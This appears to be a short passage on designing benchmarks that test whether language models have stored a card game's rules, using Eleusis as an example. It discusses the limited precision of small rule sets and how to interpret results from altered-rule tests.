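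In some games, the published rules don't settle which moves are allowed. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science* uses Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which one player makes up a secret rule and the others try to discover it. A model could know the published rules perfectly and still never find the secret one, so a test of stored knowledge should cover only the published rules.

A short rule sheet also limits how precise the result can be. If it contains only 15 separate rules, 200 questions about them would measure how well the model applies the rules but would still test only 15 stored facts. If the model knows 10 of the 15, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way. The tester should report results rule by rule. Players of small games often use house rules, so the tester should also say which version of the rules is the answer key.

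The altered-rule test is less useful for an obscure game. If the model has no stored rule, nothing interferes with the new one, and the model should score about the same with the game's real name as in disguise. But equal scores could also mean that the old rule is stored too weakly to override the one in the prompt. A gap between the two scores is therefore evidence of a stored rule, but equal scores don't rule one out.
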